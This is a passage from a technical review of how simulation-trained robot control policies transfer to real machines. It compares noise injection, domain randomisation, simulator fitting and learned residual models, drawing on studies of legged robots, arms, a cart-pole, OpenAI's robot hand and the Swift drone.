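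Adding white noise and delays to the observations reduced the number of successes on all three tasks, possibly because, as Valassakis and colleagues suspect, the noise and delay ranges were poorly tuned. On the sliding task, however, observation noise made the policy more careful, and the object fell off once instead of four times.

Policies with memory never beat those without it on the real arm. With domain randomisation, memory lowered the success rate in reaching from 62 to 14 per cent, while the rate in pushing was 33 per cent with or without it. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds are too short for a policy to infer the dynamics, or that the networks needed more tuning. Another method, which estimated the simulator's parameters during each attempt, never reached a real target. Even in simulation, its estimates were wrong by 11 to 13 per cent of the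 parameter ranges.

The team recorded 469 attempts on the real arm but apparently trained only one policy for each method and task. Repeated attempts with the same policy don't measure how much performance varies by chance between training runs.

### Torque errors that depend on the state

Random forces are easy to tune, but they lack the repeatability of real motor errors such as friction. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, imitate this repeatability without measuring the errors. They add to the policy's torques $\tau_t$ the output of a neural network with random weights:

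$$\tilde{\tau}_t = \tau_t + \sigma_{\max} \tanh\big(f_\phi(s_t)\big)$$

The network $f_\phi$ receives the state $s_t$, which includes the simulated joint angles, speeds, torques and contact forces. The simulator draws the network's weights $\phi$ at the start of each episode and never trains them, so the same state always produces the same error within an episode, but the errors change between episodes. The limit $\sigma_{\max}$ is 50 N·m for the joints, and the network also applies a force of up to 80 N to the body. Because the network has no constant terms, the error is zero when all the network's inputs are zero, for example when the robot is motionless, unpowered and touching nothing.

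This approach covers errors for which the simulator has no adjustable parameter. In domain randomisation, a wrong mass or friction also acts as an extra state-dependent torque, but the simulator's equations limit which torques can occur. A random network can produce torque patterns outside those limits, including many that no real robot would produce.

Cha and colleagues tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. Its gears have a ratio of 100 to 1, which makes the motors hard to model. They trained three policies with state-dependent errors, three with domain randomisation and three with random forces, all with random delays of up to 10 milliseconds. On the real robot, all three policies trained with state-dependent errors walked, as did two of the three trained with domain randomisation. All three trained with random forces failed.

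The policies ranked differently in the simulated tests. When Cha and colleagues added springs to the joints, which had not been part of training, the policies trained with random forces walked and those trained with domain randomisation fell. On simulated soft ground, only the policies trained with state-dependent errors kept walking. Anyone relying on these tests would have wrongly preferred random forces to domain randomisation for the real robot.

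The failure of random forces also limits how far the result from the Sawyer arm generalises. An arm bolted to a table can correct a bad movement at the next step, while a humanoid may already be falling. Repeatable gear errors may also matter more on TOCABI, but Cha and colleagues did not measure them. The comparison used three policies per method, and the advantage over domain randomisation was a difference of one policy.

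### Five per cent on a cart-pole

Xu and Tran (June 2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, used a much simpler machine, a pendulum on a cart. They trained one policy to swing the hanging pendulum upright by moving the cart, and another to keep it there. The two tasks responded differently to noise-free training. The balancing policy needed no randomised parameters, though its training included noisy actions for exploration. It worked immediately on the real cart and recovered when somebody tapped the pendulum up to about 14 degrees from vertical.

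The first swing-up policy succeeded in simulation but broke a plastic wheel on the real cart in less than two seconds. It had switched the motor from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds, which made the cart slip. When Xu and Tran later added moderate noise to the simulated states and voltages, the same violent switching appeared. A noisy simulation before the first real run could therefore have revealed the problem.

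They then smoothed the commands with a filter and trained policies with several amounts of randomisation, in some cases increasing it gradually. Only one policy worked in the lab, and it was trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5 per cent. Varying four parameters or all of them by up to 10 per cent gave policies that failed, and so did using the filter without randomisation. The successful policy typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the real pendulum upright, compared with about two seconds in simulation.

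The policies differed much less in simulation than on the real cart, where one succeeded and the others failed completely. Under the strongest simulated noise, the successful policy brought the pendulum near upright in all 100 attempts. The best policies trained with wider randomisation did so in 88 attempts, and those trained without randomisation did so in 82 or 83.

One of the three parameters determines how much force the motor produces per volt. In the scalar example from the theory section, varying a parameter like this by up to 5 per cent would lower the best gain by less than 0.1 per cent, so a more cautious policy seems an unlikely explanation. The variation may have stopped the policy from relying on exact timing during the swing, or this training run may have done well by chance. Xu and Tran changed the number of parameters, the range and the rate of increase at the same time,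 and they describe their lab results as limited evidence.

### How realistic the noise has to be

How realistic the training noise must be depends on the error. A delay or motor limit that can destabilise the robot has to be simulated at roughly its real size. On the Minitaur, random pushes did not make up for leaving it out. Smaller or unknown errors don't seem to require realistic noise. The random forces on the Sawyer arm and the random networks on TOCABI imitated no measured error, yet both produced policies that worked. But adding noise is not always enough, since a similar use of random forces failed on TOCABI.

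Training with more variation than occurs in reality can help if the variation changes between episodes, as in Jakobi's maze, and if the policy can still learn the task. On the Laikago and the cart-pole, policies trained with more variation than necessary were slower or failed. The Khepera results suggest that sensor and motor noise within an episode works best at the measured level, although the evidence is mainly how closely the robot matched the simulation.

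Among these studies, only those by Jakobi and colleagues and by Meeden compared several levels of the same per-step noise on a real robot. Both used the Khepera, which Jakobi and colleagues acknowledge is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots because its motors are precise. None of the studies multiplied a legged robot's measured errors by several factors and compared the resulting policies on the real robot.

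The small number of policies limits these experiments more than the small number of attempts. Suppose two equally good training methods each produce three policies, and three of the six work. The chance that all three successes belong to a particular method is still one in 20. A result of three against none, as with state-dependent errors against random forces on TOCABI, is therefore suggestive, but three against two is very weak evidence.

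A more conclusive experiment would not have to be much larger than those already done. Training ten policies at each of five noise levels and testing each policy ten times on a real robot would take 500 attempts, 31 more than Valassakis and colleagues recorded.

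## Simulators fitted to recordings from the real machine

In most of the robot experiments so far, engineers set the noise ranges partly from measurements and partly by guesswork. They can instead fit the simulator to recordings of the real machine. An engineer records the machine's commands and movements, replays the commands in simulation, and adjusts the simulator until its movements match the recorded ones. The engineer then checks the match on motion not used in the fit, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost any single recording. The engineer trains a policy in the fitted simulator only after this check.

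Fitting a simulator to recordings can mean changing its existing parameters (system identification) or adding a learned correction (a residual model). Either should leave fewer errors for injected noise to account for.

### Fitting a legged robot's joints

*Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) describes a method called PACE (Precise Adaptation through Continuous Evolution). The robot hangs in the air with its body fixed, so no unmeasured force from the ground disturbs the recording. For 20 to 60 seconds, all its joints swing back and forth at a rising frequency, with the legs mirroring one another so that their forces on the body cancel. A recording of a standing robot would reveal less about the motors, because the body's mass would dominate the joints' response. On the four-legged ANYmal, the body contributes 10 to 100 times as much as the legs and motors.

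Each simulated joint then follows the equation

$$I_a\,\ddot{q} + d\,\dot{q} = \text{sat}\big(P\,(\hat{q} - q + \tilde{q}_b) - D\,\dot{q}\big) + \tau_f$$

which omits a term for corrections inside the motor's firmware. Here $\hat{q}$ is the commanded angle, $q$ the actual angle, and $P$ and $D$ the known gains of the controller that turns an angle error into a torque. The function "sat" caps the torque at the motor's limit. The fit determines four numbers per joint: the inertia $I_a$, the viscous damping $d$, the Coulomb friction $\tau_f$ and the bias $\tilde{q}_b$ of the joint's zero point. With one command delay for the whole robot, that makes $4n+1$ parameters for $n$ joints, or 49 for a robot with 12. The gains have to be known in advance. If the fit could change them too, it could double every term in the equation without changing the motion.

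To find the parameters, 4,096 simulated copies of the robot replay the recorded commands in parallel, each with different values. An evolutionary algorithm computes the mean squared difference between simulated and recorded joint angles for each copy, then samples new values near those with the lowest error. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

The fit gave a delay of 7.5 milliseconds on both ANYmal and Tytan, a robot of similar weight, and a zero-position error of 1.3 degrees in one of ANYmal's hips. With domain randomisation, an engineer would have had to guess a range for each value.

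Bjelonic and colleagues checked the fitted simulators on new motion. Tytan's simulator still followed the real leg when they made the joint controller more than twice as stiff, and the simulator of Minimal, a 4-kilogram robot, reproduced sudden random steps of its joints. They also bolted a single Tytan motor to a frame and attached known weights. The fitted inertias differed from the calculated ones by 2 to 15 per cent.

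On the complete robot, however, the fitted inertia of one joint was about four times what the motor alone would explain. This was partly because the design files gave the thigh less than a third of its measured inertia, and the fit compensated by raising the motor's inertia. The simulated motion is more accurate as a result, but the fitted value no longer describes the motor itself.

### The noise that PACE keeps

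Training used fixed joint parameters and no randomised dynamics, as in Xie and colleagues' work with the Laikago. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. Bjelonic and colleagues report using PACE on more than ten other robots, including humanoids and robot hands.

During training, the PACE team still added white noise to every reading of the robot's motion, pushed the simulated robot at random, and varied the ground's friction and shape. PACE therefore replaces guesses about the motors with measurements from a short recording, but leaves the sensor noise and the robot's surroundings random. The team reports no experiment without this remaining noise, so the successful transfer does not show that a well-fitted simulator makes it unnecessary.

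### PACE against a learned motor model

On ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues compared PACE with the manufacturer's actuator network, a neural network that predicts the motors' torque. They trained three policies with the same rewards and no randomised dynamics: one with PACE, one with the actuator network and one with neither.

With the robot suspended, PACE reproduced the joint movements more accurately than the network, whose simulated joint was off by about five degrees. This test favoured PACE because the team had fitted it to the same kind of motion. On the ground, the policies trained with the two models performed about equally well, both walking at around 0.85 metres per second when told to walk at 1. The policy trained without a motor model lost its balance within about three seconds, and a crane caught the robot. The network's five-degree error apparently made little difference to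 walking, perhaps because a policy with feedback can correct it.

PACE's main advantage over the original 2019 actuator network is that it needs less data and simpler sensors. PACE used about 20 seconds of joint angles, whereas the network needed about four minutes of recordings with torque measurements, which many robots cannot provide.

The energy results are harder to interpret. ANYmal's cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance, fell by 32 per cent from 1.86 to 1.27, but the higher figure comes from an earlier study of an older robot, ANYmal C, and the lower one from ANYmal D. The new policy was also trained with a reward that directly penalised electrical and mechanical losses. Bjelonic and colleagues argue that accurate simulation let the robot walk with straighter knees, which saves energy. This is plausible, but isolating the effect of the fit would require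 a comparison on the same robot with the same reward.

In a running test, ANYmal reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only 3 in reality, because its battery could not supply more than 32 amperes. Fitting the joint equation's parameters could not have corrected this error, because the equation does not model the battery.

### Actuator networks and the average torque

Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained the 2019 network on recordings from joints with torque sensors. Such a network predicts a joint's torque from the joint's recent positions and velocities, so it can reproduce friction and delays without an equation for either.

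The approach remains in use. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained an actuator network with three layers of 64 neurons for the four-legged Unitree Go1. They combined it with randomised masses and foot friction, random pushes and noise on the observations. The resulting policy walked at up to 2 metres per second and recovered from three increasingly hard kicks. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz mention significant problems on the real robot before they added the network, but give no figures, so it is unclear how much the network contributed.

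Such a network learns an average correction. If $y$ is the measured torque, $x$ the network's input and $f(x)$ its prediction, the mean squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training can reduce the first part to zero by making the network predict the average torque for each input. The second part is the scatter of the real torque around that average, which no prediction can remove. Suppose a motor delivers 9 or 11 N·m with equal probability for the same network input. The network predicts 10 N·m every time, a torque the motor never delivers, and the simulated motor has no scatter.

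Replacing a noisy motor model with an actuator network can make a simulator more accurate on average but too predictable. An engineer can restore the scatter by measuring the network's errors on held-out recordings and injecting noise of that size. If the errors last for several steps, the injected noise should too.

### Learning the scatter as well as the average

Grounded action transformation corrects the whole robot's motion by changing the actions that reach the simulator. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, explain that it uses two learned models. The first, $f_{\text{real}}$, predicts the state that the real robot would reach after an action. The second, $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}$, finds the action that produces this state in the simulator. When the policy chooses $a$ in state $s$, the simulator executes

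$$\hat{a} = f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s,\, f_{\text{real}}(s, a)\big)$$

instead. If the real robot's knee moves only half as far as the simulated one, for example, the correction roughly halves the command. The engineer then improves the policy in the corrected simulator, records the robot again with the new policy, and repeats the process. With this method, a small humanoid called NAO learned to walk 43 per cent faster than with the hand-coded gait from which it started.

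The original version of grounded action transformation predicts a single next state, so like an actuator network it reproduces no noise. *Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this version may struggle when the real world is random. The stochastic version predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the next state, and the simulator samples from that Gaussian distribution at every step. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded transitions, so the model is fitted to their spread as well as their average.

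Desai and colleagues first compared the two versions in a small grid world where the shortest path to the goal runs along a cliff. In the target world, each move had some chance of going in a random direction. The policy trained with the original version always took the shortest path, because the agent never slipped over the edge in its corrected simulator. The policy trained with the stochastic version learned to stay away from the edge and scored higher at every noise level between zero and complete randomness.

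They also tested adding white noise at a hand-chosen level to simulated robots' actions during training, without fitting anything. This did well only when the chosen level happened to suit the target's noise, and did poorly on HalfCheetah when the target had little noise. The stochastic version took its noise level from data and did better than the original as the target became noisier.

Finally, they laid foam under the turf of a robot football pitch to make the ground uneven, and had a real NAO walk three metres across it. The table shows the results after each of two rounds of recording and training.

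| Method | Speed, round 1 (cm/s) | Falls in 10 walks | Speed, round 2 (cm/s) | Falls in 10 walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 6 | 18.5 | 10 |
| Stochastic | 16.9 | 0 | 18.0 | 1 |

The original version produced a gait that leaned forward to gain speed, while the stochastic version produced one with shorter steps. The two gaits were very similar on flat ground, which suggests that learned noise matters mainly when the surroundings vary. Each entry in the table describes ten walks with a single gait, so the results do not show how reliably either version produces a steady gait.

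The Gaussian noise is also white, meaning that the model draws a new, independent error at each step. It therefore reproduces the spread of the real errors but not how long they persist. For example, a soft patch of foam affects a foot for as long as the foot stands on it.

### Corrections to the action and to the state

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained a similar correction by reinforcement learning. Their delta-action model $\pi^\Delta$ sees the state and the policy's action and adds a correction before the simulator computes the next state:

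$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\, a_t + \pi^\Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

The delta-action model receives reward when the simulated robot, replaying a recorded action, ends up close to the recorded next state. If the real motors are too weak for a jump, the model learns to weaken the simulated leg commands until the simulated robot also fails to jump. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator and runs on the real robot without the correction. The model outputs one correction for each state and action, so it too represents repeatable error rather than scatter.

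Gao and colleagues first used a second simulator in place of the real robot and replayed the actions recorded from it in the training simulator. After one second, the simulated body was on average 81 millimetres from its recorded position without a correction, 78 after parameter fitting and 38 with the delta-action model. The fitting adjusted the body's mass, centre of mass and the controller gains but not friction or delay, so this comparison is weak evidence about PACE.

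Gao and colleagues also tried a network that corrected the next state instead of the action. After one second, it reproduced the pose of the joints slightly better than the delta-action model, with an error of 21.5 millimetres compared with 22.9. Yet policies trained with it completed only 67 per cent of the hardest motions in the second simulator, while policies trained with no correction completed all of them. They attribute this to overfitting, with small errors growing as the simulation runs. A correction to the action is more limited, because the simulator's physics still determines the next state.

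Lower replay error did not guarantee a better policy, even for the delta-action model. Training it on 1.5-second stretches gave the most accurate replay, but training it on 1-second stretches gave the best policy. An engineer who compares corrections only by how well they reproduce recordings may therefore choose one that produces a worse policy.

On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the correction reduced the tracking error in a kick from 61 to 50 millimetres. In a balancing motion that was not in the recordings, the error fell from 159 to 112 millimetres. Gao and colleagues also report that training with the learned correction worked better than training with random noise on the actions, which supports learning a correction rather than adding random noise when the error is repeatable.

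Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded motions, and two robots broke during recording because fast movements overheated their motors. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings.

### Gaussian processes and two kinds of uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from limited measurements and estimates how uncertain its predictions are. *Closing the Reality Gap by Estimating Dynamic Residuals with Gaussian Processes* (Garancini, 2025) adds a Gaussian-process correction to a simulator's transition function. In tests on a simulated cart-pole and a small real wheeled robot, the corrected simulators produced more realistic movements, and the policies came close to the best possible performance. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) mentions that the engineers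 of a racing drone also used Gaussian-process corrections.

Whether a Gaussian process reproduces noise depends on how the simulator uses it. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), which uses the method for control during operation, writes each observed error as

$$y_t = r(z_t) + v_t, \qquad v_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2)$$

The function $r$ is the repeatable part of the error in situation $z_t$, and $v_t$ is noise. Adding only the best estimate of $r$ makes a simulator no less predictable. If the simulator also draws a new $v_t$ at every step, it reproduces the scatter in the error.

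A simulator should treat the remaining uncertainty about $r$ differently, by drawing one plausible version of the function at the reset and keeping it for the episode, because the real machine has only one $r$, even if nobody knows it exactly. This would be domain randomisation with ranges set from data, narrow where recordings are plentiful and wide where there are none. It would also resemble the random networks of Cha and colleagues, but without the many torque patterns that the recordings rule out.

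### Dividing effort between measurement and randomisation

Fitting takes time on the real machine, while randomisation takes only computing time. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied this trade-off in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. In place of a real machine, they used a second simulator with the same equations as the training simulator but a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5. The engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both.

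The experiment used 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 recordings of the target under random torques, with white noise on the measured speed. The mass and length were estimated, and policies were then trained with soft actor-critic while both parameters varied by 0 to 50 per cent around the estimate. Ten training runs for each of the 25 combinations of recording count and variation range gave 250 policies. The scores are negative, and higher is better.

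Without recordings, the average score was between −771 and −717, however widely the simulator's parameters were varied. Five recordings raised it to about −420 and ten to −344, close to the best score of −337 with 50 recordings. With any recordings, the score was always highest when the parameters were not varied. Varying them by 20 per cent lowered the score by 18 to 35 points, and 50 per cent lowered it by 165 to 198.

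Very wide randomisation did not replace measurement. A policy trained without recordings, on masses and lengths drawn from 0.3 to 3.0, scored −749, even though that range contains the true values. Having to cope with the whole range made it mediocre on this particular pendulum, although Rizvi and Tomar note that it may also have needed longer training. Randomisation without recordings did help when they moved the true values further from the initial guess.

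After 50 recordings, the estimates' average distance from the true values had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64, partly because sensor noise biased the fit (the errors-in-variables problem from the section on learning). An inaccurate fit can still be useful, since the policies did best when they trained at the estimate.

The study's design favours measurement, because only two numbers were unknown and the right values would have made the simulator perfect. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more valuable for real machines, which also have backlash, contact and other effects that the simulator's equations may omit. They recommend measuring what can be measured and randomising only what remains uncertain. PACE does roughly this, and Tan and colleagues followed a similar rule in 2018.

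### Adapting a policy in learned dynamics

Fitting can also fail badly when the recordings do not contain enough information to identify a change in conditions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-legged robot of about 19 kilograms carrying an extra 15 kilograms or walking on an oily floor. In a second simulator that stood in for the real world, fitting the payload and floor friction gave a policy that succeeded in 96 per cent of walking segments with the payload but in none on the slippery floor, where the fit had estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of the true 0.25.

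The team's own method replaces the simulator with a neural network for the last stage of training. The network first learns the robot's dynamics from an ordinary simulator with randomised parameters. The engineers then run 20 different policies on the robot under the new conditions and train the network further on about 30 minutes of recordings from those runs. Finally, they train the walking policy using only the network's predictions. In the second simulator, the policy succeeded in 97 per cent of segments with the payload and 99 per cent on the slippery floor.

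A policy trained with wide randomisation, whose ranges included both conditions, walked on its knees to stay stable. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure in every segment. Their criterion is strict, since the robot did not fall, but the result illustrates how conservative a policy can become when it has to handle everything from a light load on a rough floor to a heavy load on oil.

A learned model adds the risk that the policy finds movements that work only in the model. When Dai and colleagues trained their network on recordings from a single policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that actually collapsed at once. With the same amount of data from 50 policies instead of one, the score of the resulting walking policy rose from 0.15 to 0.42, and with 320 policies it reached 0.90.

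The second safeguard is an uncertainty penalty. Several separate output layers of the network each predict the next state, and the reward falls in proportion to how much their predictions differ. SPiDR's cost similarly rises when its simulators' predictions differ. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in simulation.

| Uncertainty penalty | Heavy payload | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
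| None | 94.4 | 77.6 |
| Moderate | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Ten times stronger | 83.4 | 60.4 |

A moderate penalty helped most on the slippery floor. The strong penalty led to lower success than no penalty, probably because the policy stayed too close to familiar movements to adapt. Lengthening each imagined practice run from 2 seconds to 20 reduced success on the slippery floor to 12.6 per cent, as prediction errors accumulated.

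The method learns an average correction, and the disagreement between the predictions indicates where that average is unreliable. This disagreement does not model noise, because it shrinks as recordings accumulate, while the scatter of a real machine does not. The simulated robot also always moves to the average of the predictions.

On the real robot, the adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the oily floor. The original policy failed in every trial, but it had trained with payloads of at most 3 kilograms and much better grip. Dai and colleagues did not report real-world tests of the wide randomisation or the fitted parameters, so the evidence that learned dynamics beat those methods comes from simulation.

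### Motions missing from the recordings

PACE offers some evidence that recordings of a few motions can be enough, although their narrow coverage is the most common objection to fitting. Its policies walked and climbed stairs after a fit to legs swinging in the air. The small set of parameters helps, because inertia and friction also apply to unrecorded motions. But ANYmal's frame limited the swings to 2 hertz, so the fit could have missed faster effects.

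Another reply is to choose the recorded motions more carefully. In the simplest case, with one unknown parameter $\theta$ and white noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be smaller than

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_t \left(\partial f_t / \partial \theta\right)^2}$$

where $f_t$ is the predicted motion at step $t$. The denominator without the noise, the sum of squared sensitivities, shows how strongly the parameter affects the motion. For the elbow from the first section, the effect of friction on the next speed is proportional to the current speed. Moving the forearm twice as fast therefore halves the smallest possible error in the friction estimate, and a motionless forearm reveals nothing about it.

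In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) applied this principle to a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a 4.7-kilogram payload. They first estimated the body's mass properties and the motors' torque limits from ordinary recordings. Then they searched in simulation for the sequence of walking commands that would reveal the most about those parameters, ran it on the robot, and fitted the parameters again. Because a trained walking policy carried out the commands, the robot could make informative movements without moving erratically.

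They checked the final fit on a separate minute of driving by remote control. Compared with the original simulator, it reduced the error in the body's position by 33 per cent and in the joint angles by 28 per cent, but in the body's velocity by only 9 per cent. The next table shows errors in four tasks on the real robot, relative to those of a policy trained in the original simulator with ordinary randomisation.

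| Task | Wide randomisation | First fit | Fit with chosen motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following a velocity | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following a body tilt | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Wide randomisation made both jumps much less precise, but it followed a tilt better than the first fit did. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect that the first recordings contained too little tilting to identify the relevant parameters, which the chosen motions corrected. The fitted policies also kept the ordinary range of randomisation, so the study supports fitting first and then randomising modestly around the result.

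### Wear, temperature and hidden conditions

A recording describes the machine as it was that day. Bjelonic and colleagues assume that temperature has little effect while they collect data, and list temperature and ageing among the limitations of PACE. They found that one set of parameters can serve several ANYmal robots, though wear and different firmware may leave small errors. In the endurance tests, ANYmal walked for 82 minutes and Tytan for 104 with the same policies. The motors presumably warmed up in that time, so the policies evidently tolerated some change. In these tests, the researchers did not measure how much the parameters had drifted, or repeat the fit months later.

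Repeating the fit requires only about 20 seconds of robot motion, but the search for new parameters takes at least ten hours. Bjelonic and colleagues propose a faster remedy, a single factor that adjusts inertia and damping while the robot works, but they have not yet tested it.

Learned corrections have a related weakness. *World Translation* (2026) argues that residual methods generally assume the hidden causes of an error can be recovered from past observations. A motor's temperature, for instance, may not be apparent from a few recent joint angles. A network trained on recordings from cold and hot motors would then learn an intermediate correction instead of the right one for each temperature.

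Randomising the parameters within a narrow range around their fitted values, with a new draw for each episode, would prepare the policy for both. In Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment, a range of 20 per cent made the score about 5 to 10 per cent worse on a machine that did not drift, which gives a rough idea of the performance lost. They did not test how much such a range would help on a machine that does drift.

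## Reports from working robots and surveys of the field

Engineers who put a simulation-trained policy on a real robot usually train it with several kinds of noise at once and report whether the robot works. Their reports cover harder tasks than most of the controlled tests on robots described earlier, but seldom separate the effects of different kinds of noise. OpenAI's robot hand is a partial exception, because its engineers removed whole groups of noise from training and tested the resulting policies on the real hand.

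### OpenAI's robot hand

In 2018, OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in the palm of a Shadow Hand, a humanlike robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The policy then ran on the real hand without further training.

The engineers varied the physics between episodes, including the block's size, the masses, the friction, the joint damping and the motor strength. They added an offset to the observations that lasted the whole episode, and fresh Gaussian noise at every step. They also imitated what they called unmodelled effects, such as free play in the motors, a delay of one control step (about 80 milliseconds) on some commands, brief freezes of the tracking markers, and small random forces on the block.

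To see what each group contributed, they trained policies without it and counted how many requested orientations the real hand reached in a row, up to 50. Each policy had ten trials. A motion-capture system tracked the block in most trials, and a neural network estimated its position from ordinary camera images in the rest.

| Left out of training | Tracking | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Motion capture | 18.8 | 13 |
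| Observation noise | Motion capture | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Varied physics | Motion capture | 3.5 | 2 |
| Unmodelled effects | Motion capture | 3.5 | 2 |
| All of these | Motion capture | 1.1 | 0 |
| Nothing | Cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Observation noise | Cameras | 5.9 | 3.5 |

Leaving out either the varied physics or the unmodelled effects lowered the average score by more than 80 per cent. Leaving out the observation noise made no clear difference under motion capture, where the score dropped by 3.7 with a standard error of about 7. With cameras, which estimate position less accurately, the drop was 9.3 with a standard error of about 5. Observation noise in training therefore probably matters more when the real sensor is worse.

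The engineers tested one policy for each condition, a weakness these results share with most robot experiments. They also removed each group as a whole, so the 15-point loss from removing the unmodelled effects could come mostly from the delay, mostly from the free play in the motors, or from several effects together.

The noise also made training much slower. The policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience with all the randomisation, but only about three years without it.

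In 2019, OpenAI used the same kind of hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. For this task, its engineers developed automatic domain randomisation, which He and Xu describe as widening the parameter ranges as the policy improves. Engineers still have to choose which parameters to vary, but they don't have to guess the final width of each range. The hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts with an average scramble and 20 per cent with the hardest scrambles.

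### Swift, the racing drone

Swift, a drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues presented in 2023, races through a course of gates using only its own camera and inertial sensor. Its engineers first trained a policy in simulation, then flew the real drone, recorded its true position with motion capture, and measured two kinds of error.

The perception error was the difference between the drone's estimated and actual motion. It drifted during a flight and varied between flights, so the engineers modelled it with Gaussian processes and sampled new errors from them in simulation. These errors change smoothly as the drone flies.

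The dynamics error, which was the difference between the measured and the simulated acceleration, was largely repeatable. The engineers therefore added a fixed correction, computed from the most similar recorded situations, and continued training Swift in the corrected simulator. They used random noise to simulate the errors that were random.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The races do not show what either error model contributed, because the humans always flew against the complete system.

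Policies trained in simulation have since learned a wider range of movements. He and Xu list four-legged robots that cross obstacle courses by sight, hands that rotate many kinds of objects, and humanoids that copy human motion with their whole bodies. In 2026, a humanoid returned up to 18 table-tennis balls in a row, and a robot arm fitted pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.02 millimetres.

### Noise settings in four systems from 2026

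*HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller, used by a humanoid that plays table tennis, that was trained on almost 3,000 hours of recorded motion. It can follow full-body movements or only a few target points. *CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) transfers a set of learned behaviours from one humanoid to three others. In *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm learns to insert pegs, using the forces on its fingertips to correct its movements. In *Remember Where You Walk* (Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot learns to explore mazes and remember their layout.

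| Setting | HoloMotion-2 | CrossBFM | InsertAnything | Maze exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Commands 0–10 ms late | Commands 0–20 ms late | None listed | Terrain readings up to 60 ms late; command delay without a stated range |
| Motor strength | Controller gains ±10% | Controller gains ±20% | Arm stiffness 100–300 N/m | Varied, no stated range |
| Encoder bias | ±0.01 rad | ±0.01 rad | None listed; bias on the hand's orientation instead | None listed |
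| Sensor noise | Joint angles ±0.01 rad | Joint angles ±0.01 rad | Position 0.5 mm, force 0.1 N (standard deviations) | Estimated position ±0.20 m |
| Pushes | Every 1–3 s, up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction | Same | None listed | Up to 0.3 m/s |

The two humanoid systems use closely matching settings. Their pushes match even in the rotation they add, up to 0.52 radians per second for tilting and 0.78 for turning. These are about 30 and 45 degrees per second, round numbers that were more likely chosen than measured. Both systems also vary foot friction from 0.3 to 1.2. Two teams working with different robots are unlikely to have picked identical values independently, so the settings probably come from shared code or earlier projects.

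This agreement is not evidence that the ranges are right. The encoder bias of 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) is less than half the 1.3-degree error that PACE found in one of ANYmal's hips. HoloMotion-2's maximum delay of 10 milliseconds is shorter than the 12.6 milliseconds that Chuang and colleagues measured in the motors of their robot hand. The humanoids may well have better sensors and faster motors than those machines, but only measurements can show whether they do.

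Some noise values may also not be directly comparable between papers. HoloMotion-2 and CrossBFM, which both train humanoids, list joint-speed noise of up to 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. However, CrossBFM multiplies joint speeds by 0.05 before the policy receives them. If it adds the noise after this step, the 0.1 corresponds to 2 radians per second, which is four times the HoloMotion-2 value instead of a fifth of it.

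"Motor strength" in the humanoid systems means the gains of the joint controllers. Neither team lists any variation in maximum torque, which a drained battery reduces.

The missing latency in InsertAnything probably matters little. Ma and colleagues smooth the arm's commands by giving each new command a weight of 0.2, which delays them by four decisions on average. At 15 decisions a second on the real robot, the delay is more than a quarter of a second, so another 10 milliseconds of latency would hardly change the motion.

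### How the teams chose and tested their ranges

None of the four teams uses a measurement to justify its ranges for delay, motor strength or pushes. They give a general purpose, such as tolerating differences between the simulator and the robot, and then list the numbers. This fits He and Xu's judgment that ranges are still chosen largely empirically.

Do and colleagues test how sensitive their method is to mistakes in converting human motion to a robot's joints by adding an offset of 0.027 radians. Unlike their actuator and sensor noise, this offset is based on data. It is the difference between two plausible settings of the conversion software.

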